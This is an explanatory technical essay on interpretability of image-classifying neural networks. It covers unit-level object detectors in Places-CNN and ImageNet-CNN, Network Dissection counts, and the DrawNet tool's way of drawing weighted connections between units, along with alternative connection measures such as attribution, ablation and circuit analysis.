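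The procedure can only keep or remove outlined objects whole, which biases the count towards objects. If a network recognised bedrooms by the texture of the quilt, the procedure would still keep the whole bed. The test also uses only the network's final output, so it can't show whether any single unit detects beds.

### Detectors for objects without labels

The labels that workers gave to individual units are more direct evidence. In pool5 of Places-CNN, 15 units detect buildings, 9 detect people and 6 detect lamps. Each lamp unit responds to a different type of lamp, and the people units respond to people at different scales or doing different things.

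In ImageNet-CNN, 15 units detect dogs and several more detect parts of dogs, such as legs. This is less surprising because many of ImageNet's categories are animals. Compared with Places-CNN, it has more units for colours, simple elements and object parts, and fewer for whole objects and scenes. Both networks seem to break their categories into components, with Places-CNN breaking scenes into objects and ImageNet-CNN breaking objects into parts.

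The total number of object detectors is uncertain. The 2014 paper reports that 115 of the 256 pool5 units in Places-CNN do not detect objects, which leaves 141. Zhou's later slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give 151 for Places-CNN and 59 for ImageNet-CNN. The sources do not explain why the two Places-CNN counts differ.

Both totals for Places-CNN are also surprisingly high. Only about 60% of units in a layer passed the 75% precision test, which would be about 154 units in pool5. If 151 of those detected objects, almost none would be left to detect textures, parts or scenes. The totals may include units that failed the 75% test. They may also count surfaces as objects, because the researchers matched the workers' labels to SUN's object categories, which include roads and grass.

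A later check by Zhou, Bau and colleagues gave a lower number. They asked raters whether the human descriptions of AlexNet's units were valid. The raters accepted the descriptions of 194 conv5 units, of which 114 detected objects, 23 textures, 21 scenes, 16 parts, 12 colours and 8 materials. The paper does not state whether this AlexNet was the one trained on scenes.

Network Dissection, which uses an IoU cut-off of 0.04, finds even fewer. Zhou, Bau and Torralba applied it to the last convolutional layer of each of two networks, AlexNet and a much deeper ResNet, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. The table compares their counts with the totals based on workers' labels.

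| Network and training data | Method | Units in layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | workers' labels | 256 | 141 or 151 | not given |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | workers' labels | 256 | 59 | not given |
| AlexNet, Places | IoU | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | IoU | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet, Places | IoU | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | IoU | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |

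AlexNet has about 2.5 times as many object detectors after training on scenes as after training on ImageNet when counted by workers' labels, and 1.7 times as many when counted by IoU. For ResNet, training on ImageNet produces more detectors, although they cover fewer different objects. Zhou, Bau and Torralba conclude that scene training leads to more object detectors in the same architecture. That is true of both architectures if we count different objects, but only of AlexNet if we count units.

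The concept list may also favour the scene networks. Broden, the image collection used to compute the IoU scores, takes many of its objects from ADE, a collection of scene photographs. A unit that detects one breed of dog can only match the general label "dog", so the many such units in an ImageNet network would together count as detecting a single object.

Places has no object labels, but some of its scene labels indicate which objects are present. Beds appear mostly in bedrooms and a few similar categories, so the label "bedroom" is a good indication of a bed. Detectors for objects found in many categories, such as lamps and people, are stronger evidence that object detectors can emerge without object labels, because no single scene label indicates those objects. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in VGG-16 is an intermediate case. Five of the training categories concern aviation: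 airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs in these categories do not always show an airplane, so a unit that only recognised airports would often be active where there was none.

### How well the units locate objects

If a unit detects beds, its activations should also show where the bed is. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the outlined objects in SUN, using IoU (which they call the Jaccard index) and *average precision*. To calculate average precision, we rank candidates from strongest activation to weakest. At each correct candidate, we note what share of the candidates up to and including that one are correct, and we average these shares. If the only three correct candidates are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92.

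| Object | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the performance of many units as very high. That is fair for the bed unit but overstates how well the wardrobe unit performs. The units for billiard tables and washing machines would fall below the 0.04 cut-off that Network Dissection later used, though the two methods define a unit's region differently.

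The two measures differ most for billiard tables, with an average precision of 42.6% but an IoU of only 3.2%. If average precision was calculated by ranking pixels, a value that high would guarantee that some threshold gives an IoU of at least 20%. Either the threshold used was therefore far from the best one, or the ranking was of whole images. In the second case, the unit identifies the right photographs but outlines the table badly.

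We can't compare average precision between objects without knowing how common each object is, because a random ranking's average precision roughly equals the share of candidates that are correct. A score of 47.2% for buildings would be only slightly better than chance if buildings appeared in 40% of images, while 34.4% for washing machines would be far above chance if they appeared in 1%.

### Useful objects and common objects

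A network might learn to detect the most common objects, or those that are most useful for distinguishing scenes. Walls are the most common object in SUN, but nearly every indoor scene has them. Beds are much rarer, but seeing one narrows the scene down to a few categories.

To measure usefulness, Zhou and colleagues used the SUN outlines to calculate how well each object class alone identifies each scene category. They then counted the categories for which each object was the most informative. The number of pool5 units per object correlates with this count at 0.84 and with the object's frequency at 0.54.

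Common objects may also tend to be useful, in which case the two correlations partly measure the same thing. The paper does not report the correlation between frequency and usefulness. If we call it ρ, the correlation between units and usefulness after allowing for frequency is

(0.84 − 0.54ρ) / √((1 − 0.54²)(1 − ρ²)).

This is at least 0.76 for any value of ρ. It is lowest at ρ = 0.64, where frequency has no remaining correlation with the number of units after controlling for usefulness. As long as the relationships are roughly linear, frequency can't explain away the link between usefulness and the number of units.

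However, the measure of usefulness is crude. An object that comes second in every category gets a count of zero, even though detecting it would help a network greatly. A few objects with many units, such as buildings, which have 15, can also strongly affect a correlation.

A correlation within one network can't establish that object detectors form because they are useful for classification. A better test would keep the photographs and change the labels. If the Places images were relabelled as indoor or outdoor, the network would no longer need to tell bedrooms from kitchens, and fewer units should detect beds. Comparing Places-CNN with ImageNet-CNN can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the photographs differ too.

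Zhou and colleagues write that the units that do not detect objects may reflect incomplete learning or a second representation based on textures or parts. They can't rule out other representations alongside the one based on objects.

### When detectors appear during training

Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed the conv5 units of an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 iterations. Each iteration uses 256 images, so the network had processed about 2.56 million images by then, slightly more than one pass through the training set. The standard training run lasts 300,000 iterations, or 32 passes, and they continued one run to 3 million iterations.

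Some units settled much earlier. Unit 138 detected snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. Others changed what they detected. Units 74 and 108 both responded to roads at first, but one later became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. Cars and airplanes are often photographed on tarmac, so these units may have begun by detecting the surroundings and then narrowed to the object.

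Zhou, Bau and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units generally learn to detect textures or materials before objects. A unit's learning therefore doesn't follow the order of the layers, where textures come before objects.

The starting point of 10,000 iterations depends on the IoU cut-off of 0.04. A unit whose IoU with cars rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.08 enters the count only when it passes that cut-off. If many units improve slowly at the same time, detectors could seem to appear suddenly.

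### Changing the task of a trained network

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an already trained network on new data. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to classify scenes. They also took one trained on Places and fine-tuned it to classify ImageNet objects. The number of different objects with a detector first fell and then rose in the network fine-tuned on scenes, and slowly declined in the one fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both changes are consistent with the AlexNet comparison, where training on scenes gave the higher count.

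About half of the units kept their concept, 139 of 256 in the network retrained on scenes and 135 in the one retrained on ImageNet. Many of the others changed in ways that suit the new task. In the network retrained on scenes, two dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pastures and corrals. In the network retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

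A unit's old concept still influenced its new one. Of the 117 units that changed in the move to scenes, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture, 18 similar colours and 13 a similar type of object. Only 8 had no clear similarity. Unit 15, for example, first detected white dogs, then briefly had "white" and "crystalline" as its best label, and ended up detecting waterfalls.

This is good evidence that the task affects what units detect, because each network starts from a fixed set of weights and then changes under new training. But two controls are missing. A unit that matches two concepts almost equally well could switch labels even if the task stayed the same, so it would help to know how many labels change when training continues on the old data. Unrelated concepts also often share a colour or shape, so the 109 units whose old and new concepts have some similarity should be compared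 with random pairs of concepts.

### Depth, width and regularisation

Object detectors are more common in deeper layers. In the AlexNet whose unit descriptions the raters checked, the share of units they accepted as object detectors rises from 2% in conv1 to 9% in conv2, 28% in conv3, 33% in conv4 and 45% in conv5. The 2% is doubtful because a conv1 unit depends on only an 11-by-11-pixel square of the image. The two conv1 units counted as object detectors probably respond to a colour or edge that workers named after an object.

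Bau and colleagues found a similar progression within the last layers of VGG-16. The final convolutional layer has units that detect 51 different objects and 22 parts, while the layer two before it has units that detect 28 objects and 25 parts. The number of different parts is highest in that earlier layer, as we would expect if later units combine parts into objects.

Comparing whole networks is harder. Zhou, Bau and colleagues rank them by the number of different concepts that the last convolutional layer detects:

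ResNet > DenseNet > VGG > GoogLeNet > AlexNet.

They suggest that depth helps, but the ranking does not consistently follow depth. VGG-16 ranks above the deeper GoogLeNet, and the 152-layer ResNet ranks above the 161-layer DenseNet. The paper also acknowledges that counting different concepts may favour networks with more units. VGG detects the most different concepts relative to its number of units.

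A version of AlexNet with 768 conv5 units instead of 256 detected many more different concepts, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. With 1,024 or 2,048 units, the number of concepts hardly increased further. Either AlexNet can't separate more concepts, or more concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes.

But the wider network also lacks the standard AlexNet's two fully connected layers, which can combine and transform the conv5 activations before the output layer. Instead, it averages each conv5 feature map and computes every scene score as a weighted sum of these averages. Without the two layers, conv5 may have to represent concepts more explicitly, so the extra units may not account for all of the increase.

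The starting weights have little effect on the number of detectors. In three repeat training runs from new random weights, AlexNet reached nearly the same accuracy, 50.0%, and developed similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout from the fully connected layers lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

Accuracy was 50.5% with batch normalisation, which sharply reduces the number of detectors. *Network Dissection* (2017) suggests that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the activations, making it easier for training to rotate the representation out of alignment with single units.

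This explanation is incomplete, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and does not mix units. Batch normalisation also does not prevent detectors from forming in general, since ResNet and DenseNet use it throughout and have the most detectors of the networks in the ranking. The loss of detectors in AlexNet may depend on how batch normalisation interacts with that network's design.

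### Training without category labels

In *self-supervised* learning, the training signal comes from the images or videos themselves. A network might restore the colours of a grey photograph, put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, or predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined twelve such networks, nearly all based on AlexNet. The networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none detected as many different concepts as the AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories.

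The concepts that did emerge often suit the task. The colouring network receives images without colour and has almost no colour detectors. The sound network has a car unit (IoU 0.063) and a head unit (0.061), and both cars and people make characteristic sounds. The puzzle network also has a head unit (0.091). All three scores are lower than the 0.167 of the best texture unit in the network that learned to track objects in video.

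Some of the examples are weak. The slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, include a creek unit from the sound network with an IoU of 0.031 and a tree unit from the colouring network with an IoU of 0.039, both below the cut-off of 0.04.

The self-supervised networks also learned from different images, including video frames, so the training data varies as well as the task. All of these tasks date from 2015 to 2017, and the results may not hold for later forms of self-supervision.

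Object detectors also emerge when a network is trained with captions instead of category labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many in an 18-layer ResNet that they trained from scratch as part of a captioning system, using photographs with five captions each. But captions usually name the main objects in a picture, so this network received more direct information about objects than Places-CNN did.

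Bau and colleagues found object units in a generator trained, without labels, to produce pictures of kitchens. In its fifth layer, in the middle of the network, 19 units match objects, 41 match parts, six match colours and one matches a material. One unit's activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will contain a large window. Units can therefore come to match objects without scene labels, at least in a generator. However, the training pictures were all kitchens, so someone had already sorted them by scene.

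### Why single units

The task explains why a network needs information about beds, but not why it puts that information in one unit. In the rotation experiment, mixing the conv5 units at random removed most of the matches with concepts but hardly affected accuracy once the later layers had been retrained. Those layers can therefore use the information in either form, so something else must cause the network to put it in single units.

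Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The disagreement may come from judging units by their top images alone, which can make random combinations look better than they are. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show a random combination whose top images look like those of a consistent head detector, but whose IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single head unit.

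The ReLU could explain the preference for single units, because it removes negative values from each unit separately. Suppose one unit has a value of 3 for lamps before the ReLU, and another has −2 for dogs. The ReLU keeps the 3 but changes the −2 to 0, which removes the evidence against a dog. If the two units had instead measured the 45-degree mixtures of lamp and dog, their values would be (3 − 2)/√2 ≈ 0.7 and (3 + 2)/√2 ≈ 3.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU would change neither, and the −2 for dogs would still contribute to both. A network can therefore discard weak evidence for a concept more easily if one unit measures that concept.

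But the ReLU can't determine which concepts get units. AlexNets with the same ReLUs have many object detectors after training on scenes and few after most self-supervised tasks. An AlexNet with random weights ranks last in the comparison in *Network Dissection*. The task and the ReLU may both be necessary, with the task making certain concepts useful and the ReLU favouring one unit for each.

Object detectors may also emerge because the network can reuse them across categories. A lamp unit can help recognise bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so the network does not have to learn a separate lamp detector for each. This would explain why, in Bau and colleagues' ablation experiment, the units that were important for many scene categories tended to match concepts best.

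IoU could produce the same pattern, because very rare concepts get low scores even from a perfect detector and probably matter for fewer scene categories too. To test reuse directly, we could train networks on the same photographs and vary how many categories contain each object, while keeping the object's total frequency the same.

A similar experiment could test the role of the ReLU by replacing it with a function that treats all directions alike. The function would multiply all the activations at a position by the same factor, which would depend only on their combined size. If single units still matched concepts more often than random directions did, the ReLU could not be the reason.

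## DrawNet: drawing units by what they see and joining them by their weights

A label such as "lamp" describes what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes that response from the layer below. That computation depends on the learned weights, which are easy to look up in a copy of the trained network but hard to interpret on their own. *Filter visualization*, an example notebook for the neural-network software Caffe, displays 48 of the 256 conv2 filters in AlexNet. Each filter has a 5×5 grid of weights for each of its 48 conv1 inputs, so the picture consists of 48 × 48 = 2,304 small grey squares. A bright spot in one square might show that a conv2 unit depends strongly on conv1 unit 31, but this is of little use without knowing what unit 31 responds to.

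DrawNet, a tool by Cichy and colleagues, shows a picture of what each unit responds to and draws lines between connected units.

### Pictures and lines

When the user chooses a unit, DrawNet draws its strongest connections to units in the previous and next layers. Thicker lines represent larger weights. Cichy and colleagues' published example starts from one unit in layer 1 and follows the strongest connections up to layer 5.

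DrawNet shows each layer-1 unit as its filter, which can be displayed as a small colour image because its weights apply directly to pixel colours. Filters in later layers can't be displayed this way, so DrawNet shows each unit in layers 2 to 5 as a grey dot with the four images that activate it most. In the study's pictures of individual units, shading marks the part of each image that drives the response. Cichy and colleagues located this part using the unit's empirical receptive field.

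The picture at each node shows a unit's receptive field, and the lines between nodes are based on the learned weights. The pictures come from running images through the network, so a different collection of images could change them, but the lines would stay the same.

Because the two sources are separate, agreement between them is informative. If a thick line joins a unit whose images show wheels to a unit whose images show cars, that match was not built into the method. But people can think of a reason to connect many pairs of pictures, such as grass and dogs, or windows and buses. A fair test would mix real lines with random ones and ask people to tell them apart, but Cichy and colleagues do not report one.

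Four images are also a small sample. Suppose a unit responds to both horses and dogs, and each top image is equally likely to show either. The chance that all four show the same animal is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. The node would then look like a detector for that animal alone. If all four showed horses, a line to the node from a unit for dogs' muzzles would look like a mistake.

*Visualizing Weights*, an article on methods for displaying weights, uses pictures in the same way and compares them to the variable names a programmer assigns when working out what a compiled program does. Its pictures are often *feature visualizations*, which are images generated automatically to represent a unit, whereas DrawNet uses photographs.

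Cichy and colleagues used DrawNet in their 2016 study to illustrate the network they compared with human brain activity. They had trained this network, which has the AlexNet design, on about 900,000 images of 683 kinds of object. Readers could use the tool to see what the network's units responded to and how they were connected, but the comparison with the brain did not depend on the diagrams. The journal version, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), omits the units' images from the printed figure for copyright reasons and directs readers to the online tool.

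DrawNet is also called DrawCNN. MIT CSAIL lists it under that name on the page for the Places database, and the web address in Zhou's slides contains both names. Georgia Tech's lecture slides *What's going on inside deep networks?* use the tool to introduce the question of how convolutional networks represent objects.

### Which lines to draw

The AlexNet design has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers and about 233,000 connected pairs of units in neighbouring layers. Drawing every connection would cover the screen, so DrawNet draws only those whose weight exceeds 0.75 times the chosen unit's largest weight. If a unit's largest weight is 0.20, the cut-off is 0.15.

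The number of lines depends on how the weights compare with the largest one, so it can misrepresent how many inputs matter. For example, a conv3 unit takes input from all 256 units of pool2. If one weight is 0.20 and the other 255 are 0.05, DrawNet draws a single line, which represents only 1.5% of the total weight. The unit then seems to depend on one input, although the others together could contribute far more. If all 256 weights were 0.05, DrawNet would draw 256 lines.

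Whether DrawNet draws a connection can also depend on which end the user selects. Suppose the largest outgoing weight of a conv3 unit is 0.10 and leads to a conv4 unit whose largest incoming weight is 0.30. DrawNet draws the connection when the user selects the conv3 unit, where the cut-off is 0.075, but not when the user selects the conv4 unit, where the cut-off is 0.225.

This example assumes that DrawNet calculates separate cut-offs for incoming and outgoing weights. Cichy and colleagues do not specify whether it does. With a single cut-off, a unit whose largest incoming weight is 0.20 and largest outgoing weight is 0.10 would have no outgoing lines.

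Other tools reduce the clutter differently. *iNNspector* (2024) describes a debugging tool that draws only the k largest weights between two layers. This fixes the number of lines, but a unit with only moderate weights may have none. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes CNNVis, which groups similar units into clusters and bundles the lines between them. CNNVis can therefore show a large network as a whole, while DrawNet shows the connections of one unit at a time.

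A more radical solution is to train a network in which most weights are zero. Neuronpedia, a website for examining the insides of neural networks, worked with OpenAI on a viewer for one such network, a transformer trained on Python code. The viewer shows one unit in the middle, the channels that carry information into and out of it, and other units that use those channels, with automatically generated labels. Neuronpedia warns that the work has not yet been fully validated.

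A DrawNet diagram resembles what *Zoom In*, an article about the inner workings of vision networks, calls a *circuit*, which is a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. However, the diagram leaves out every connection below the cut-off, including ones that the computation may need.

### Negative weights

A negative weight means that activity in the lower unit reduces the activation of the upper one. Cichy and colleagues do not state whether DrawNet compares signed weights or their absolute values. The choice affects which lines appear. Suppose a unit has four inputs with weights 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 and −0.25:

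| Rule | Maximum | Cut-off | Weights drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed values | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 and 0.17 |
| Absolute values | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.20 and −0.25 |

The signed rule omits the strongest connection because it is negative. The absolute rule includes it, but the higher cut-off removes the line for 0.17. If all four inputs have an activation of 1, they contribute 0.26 in total. The two weights drawn under the signed rule add up to 0.37, and the two drawn under the absolute rule add up to −0.05. From the second drawing, a reader could wrongly conclude that the inputs suppress the unit.

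Applying the 0.75 rule to positive and negative weights separately would keep 0.20, 0.17 and −0.25. The diagram would also have to distinguish the signs, for example by colour. Otherwise the thickest line, for −0.25, would look like the strongest excitation. The published DrawNet figure has coloured lines, but Cichy and colleagues say only that the colours are meant to make the lines easier to see.

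Some units depend mostly on negative weights. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes black-and-white detectors in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which are inhibited by colourful features and so respond when colour is absent. Under a signed rule, DrawNet would hide most of the connections that explain this behaviour. It would draw no connections for a unit with only negative weights, even though a positive bias could still make the unit active. For example, if the largest weight were −0.02, the cut-off would be −0.015, and none of the weights would exceed it.

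### Turning a grid into one number

The connection between two convolutional units is a grid of weights, but a line drawn between them has only one thickness. In Caffe's AlexNet, the conv3 weights are stored as 384 × 256 grids, each containing 3×3 numbers. DrawNet must summarise each grid before it can apply a cut-off, and neither version of the study describes how it does this.

Two invented grids show why this matters. Grid A has 0.2 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and −0.2 in the right column. Grid B has 0.05 in all nine cells.

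| Summary | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0 | 0.45 |
| Largest weight | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the absolute weights | 1.20 | 0.45 |

With the sum, the diagram shows a line for grid B but none for grid A. With either of the other two summaries, grid A has the larger value. Grid A compares the lower unit's activity on the left with its activity on the right, while grid B adds up the activity over the whole area. Both grids can be important to the upper unit, but neither of the other two summaries shows how they differ.

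Some patterns in the weights are visible only in their spatial layout, so a diagram with one number per connection cannot show them. *Weight Banding* examines one such pattern, bands in the weights of the final convolutional layer, which appear in vision networks that average each feature map over all positions before the output. To show the bands, it reduces the input units to a few combinations but keeps the position of each weight. It suggests that the bands help preserve information about the larger structure of an image.

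### Weights and activity

A lower unit's contribution to a higher one is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. A connection with a weight of 0.20 from a unit with an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.02, while one with a weight of 0.10 from a unit with an activation of 2 contributes 0.20, ten times as much. If 0.20 is the largest weight, the cut-off is 0.15, so DrawNet draws only the first connection, even though it contributes less.

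The choice of image is only part of the problem. With ReLUs, we can make a unit's activations smaller and its outgoing weights larger without changing what the network computes. Suppose the unit with an activation of 2 is in conv3. Halving its incoming weights and bias would lower its activation to 1 on the same image, and doubling its outgoing weights would raise the weight of its connection from 0.10 to 0.20. The contribution would still be 0.20, and the network's output would stay the same. But both connections would now have a weight of 0.20, so DrawNet would draw both.

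Training limits this freedom somewhat. Cichy and colleagues used *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero and so discourages very large weights on one side of a unit. Even with weight decay, units can still differ in their typical activation, so weights from different units are not directly comparable. Multiplying each weight by the lower unit's average activation would make the comparison fairer.

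*iNNspector* shows the units joined by the k largest weights, along with those that have the ten highest and ten lowest mean activations. But a unit that responds strongly to only a few images can have a low mean. A lamp unit with an activation of 20 on 1% of images and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.2, which is lower than that of a unit with a constant activation of 1. On the images with lamps, though, the lamp unit contributes 20 times as much as the other unit for the same weight. To explain a response to particular images, we need the activations on those images.

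### Steps and gaps between layers

DrawNet shows the pooling stage of layers 1, 2 and 5 and the convolutional stage of layers 3 and 4. Pooling has no weights, so a line between conv4 and pool5 can only represent the weights of conv5. A pool5 unit's activation on an image depends only on the largest conv5 value in its pooling window, so smaller values in the window have no effect.

Normalisation also changes a unit's output before the next layer's weights multiply it. Krizhevsky and colleagues replace the activation a_i of unit i at each position with

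b_i = a_i / (2 + 0.0001 · Σ_j a_j²)^0.75,

where the sum includes unit i and the two units on either side of it in the layer's numbering. If unit i has an activation of 20 and its four neighbours are silent, b_i is 11.7. If each neighbour has an activation of 100, b_i drops to 5.2. Through a weight of 0.20, the unit contributes 2.3 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. The numbering is arbitrary, so the neighbours may respond to quite different patterns, and no line in DrawNet represents their effect.

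The order of pooling and normalisation also varies. Krizhevsky and colleagues normalise before pooling, whereas Caffe's version of AlexNet pools first. Cichy and colleagues used Caffe and also list pooling before normalisation. If their network follows that order, the pool1 and pool2 activations that DrawNet plots differ slightly from the values the next layer receives, because normalisation comes in between.

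AlexNet's split into two halves leaves some pairs of units with no connection, and Caffe's version keeps the split. Without the split, the network would have about 369,000 connected pairs between neighbouring convolutional layers instead of 233,000. A missing line may therefore mean that the weight is below the cut-off or that no weight exists. If a conv4 unit for wheels and a conv5 unit for cars are in opposite halves, DrawNet can't join them, even if wheels would help detect cars.

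Information can cross between the halves at conv3, where each unit takes input from all of pool2. The conv5 car unit could therefore still depend on wheels through conv3 and conv4 units in its own half, a route that a single line between two pictures doesn't show.

### How receptive fields nest

The weights also determine how an upper unit's receptive field is built from the fields of the units below. AlexNet's strides up to pool2 multiply to 16, so neighbouring positions in the pool2 map are 16 pixels apart in the image. A conv3 filter is three positions wide and three high, so horizontally its inputs are centred 16 pixels to the left of the filter's centre, at the centre, and 16 pixels to the right.

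Zhou and colleagues measured an average pool2 field 37.4 pixels wide in Places-CNN. Three such fields with centers 16 pixels apart span 16 + 37.4 + 16 = 69.4 pixels, but the measured conv3 field is only 52.1 pixels wide. The same addition with theoretical fields gives 16 + 67 + 16 = 99 pixels, which is the theoretical width of a conv3 field.

An obvious explanation is that the outer weights of a conv3 filter matter less than the central ones. If only the central weights mattered, the field would stay about 37 pixels wide. The measured width is between 37 and 69 pixels, so the outer weights appear to have some influence, though perhaps less than the central ones.

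Another explanation is that the fields fade towards their edges. Near the middle, all three fields overlap and their effects add up, while the far left and right are covered only by the faint edge of a single field. The combined effect there may be too small to count even if all the weights are equal.

We can estimate how much this matters by treating each pool2 field as a bell curve. If 37.4 pixels is the curve's width at half its maximum, the sum of three equal curves is 52 pixels wide at half its maximum, which matches the measured width without any reduction in the outer weights. If 37.4 pixels is instead the width at a tenth of the maximum, three equal curves give a width of 67 pixels. That width would fall to 52 if the outer positions had about a fifth of the central position's influence.

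Conv4 shows a similar pattern. Its filters also cover three positions 16 pixels apart, so three conv3 fields, each 52.1 pixels wide, together span 84.1 pixels. Modeling these fields as equal bell curves gives a width of 62 pixels at half the maximum and 77 at a tenth. The measured conv4 field is 60.0 pixels wide.

Since Zhou and colleagues do not state their cut-off, the measured widths cannot show whether the outer weights are weaker. A more reliable test would be to average the absolute weights at each of the nine positions, over all conv3 filters, and see whether they decline away from the centre. But an average does not describe individual connections, because a conv3 unit might have a large central weight for one input and a large corner weight for another.

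These differences are useful because the position of a weight shows where the unit responds to a part. Suppose one pool2 unit responds to dark spots and another to horizontal bars, and a conv3 unit has large weights for the spot unit at the top left and top right of its grid and for the bar unit at the bottom centre. The conv3 unit responds most strongly to two spots 32 pixels apart with a bar 32 pixels below them, an arrangement like a small face.

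Turning both grids upside down would make the unit respond to an upside-down face. The weights would have the same sizes, so DrawNet would draw the same two lines with the same thickness, though the images at the node might show the difference. *Visualizing Weights* recommends showing the grids for several inputs side by side, which would preserve the arrangement.

The positions are only approximate. The feature behind a pool2 value can lie up to 8 pixels from the centre in any direction because of pooling in that layer, and the earlier pooling step adds to this. Neighbouring fields also overlap. In pool2 they are 37 pixels wide and share 21 pixels (57%), and in conv4 they are 60 pixels wide and share 44 (73%). A conv5 unit with large weights at neighbouring positions may therefore respond to one large part that activates the same conv4 unit at both positions, rather than to two separate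 parts.

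## Other ways to establish a connection between units

DrawNet connects two units if the weight between them is large compared with the chosen unit's largest weight. But "unit A is connected to unit B" can also mean that A belongs to a group of units with strong weights to B's group, that A contributed a lot to B's activation on certain images, or that B's activation changes when we switch A off. Each requires its own calculation, and the results can conflict even in a network of three units.

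### A three-unit example

Suppose a car unit takes input from a wheel unit with a weight of 0.5 and from a window unit with a weight of 0.2, and has a bias of −2.5. On one photograph, the wheel unit has an activation of 2 and the window unit has an activation of 10. The car unit's activation is then

max(0, 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 − 2.5) = 0.5.

| Calculation | Wheel unit | Window unit | Stronger connection |
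|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | wheel |
| Average weight of the group | 0.35 | 0.35 | one line for both |
| Attribution (weight × activation) | 1 | 2 | window |
| Ablation (drop in the car unit's activation) | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |

The group average applies if we group the wheel and window units because both are active on cars. Ablation gives the two units equal scores because the car unit needs both inputs. If we remove either one, the sum falls below zero and the ReLU outputs zero.

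The tie depends on setting the removed unit to zero. Suppose the wheel unit's average activation over many images is 1.5 and the window unit's is 9. Replacing the wheel unit's activation with its average lowers the car unit's activation by 0.25, while doing the same for the window unit lowers it by 0.20, so the wheel unit now matters slightly more.

The results change again in a photograph where a tree hides the windows. The window unit's activation is 0 and the sum is −1.5, so the car unit's activation is 0. The wheel unit still contributes 1 to the sum, but switching it off doesn't change the car unit's activation. The derivative of the car unit's activation with respect to the wheel unit's is also zero, so an attribution method that uses derivatives would show no connection on this image.

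### Reading the weights in full

In 2020 and 2021, the online journal Distill ran a series of articles on circuits, mostly in InceptionV1. One of them, *Zoom In*, describes a car-detecting unit in mixed4c, a layer in the second half of the network. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* that the three units in the layer below with the largest weights to this car detector respond to windows, car bodies and wheels.

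DrawNet's rule might pick out the same three units, but it would leave out the grid of weights behind each line. These grids show that windows excite the car unit at the top of its filter and wheels excite it at the bottom. The unit therefore responds to windows above wheels, and we would expect a weaker response to the same parts in the wrong places.

*Visualizing Weights* shows this arrangement in another way. A filter has one weight for every input unit at each position in its grid. The weights at a position define a direction in the layer below, and we can generate an image that strongly activates it. For the car unit, the images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. A single image per position is less helpful when the position responds to several unrelated things.

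The curve detectors in *Zoom In* show why the negative weights matter too. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights follow the curve, and the weights around them are negative or near zero. The later unit is therefore most active when early detectors respond to short pieces of curve all along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it.

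Inhibition has a larger role in the network's dog-head circuit, which spans four layers. Separate units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, and at each step the units for one direction inhibit those for the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. A simpler network could have worked without using the positions of the eyes, fur and snout, and we can rule this out only by examining the positions and signs of the weights.

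One way to test such an explanation is to build the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the design they had found in InceptionV1. They then showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the handmade units responded much as the learned ones did. This is strong evidence that the main weights are enough to detect curves, though a test on drawn curves can't show what the smaller weights do on photographs.

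### Weights across several layers

Two units in layers that are not adjacent have no weight between them, but we can calculate an *expanded weight* by multiplying the weights along every route and adding up the products. For unit i, unit k two layers above it, and the units j in between, the expanded weight is

e_ki = Σ_j w_kj · w_ji.

If each weight is a grid, the products are convolutions, so two 3×3 grids combine into a 5×5 grid. The calculation ignores the ReLU in the middle layer. *Visualizing Weights* computes expanded weights as gradients, after removing every non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one.

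Expanded weights are especially useful in InceptionV1 because many of its filters get their input from a narrow *bottleneck* layer, which compresses many feature maps into a few. Bottleneck units are often polysemantic, so it is easier to skip them and look at the wider layer below. The grids in *Zoom In* also show expanded weights of this kind.

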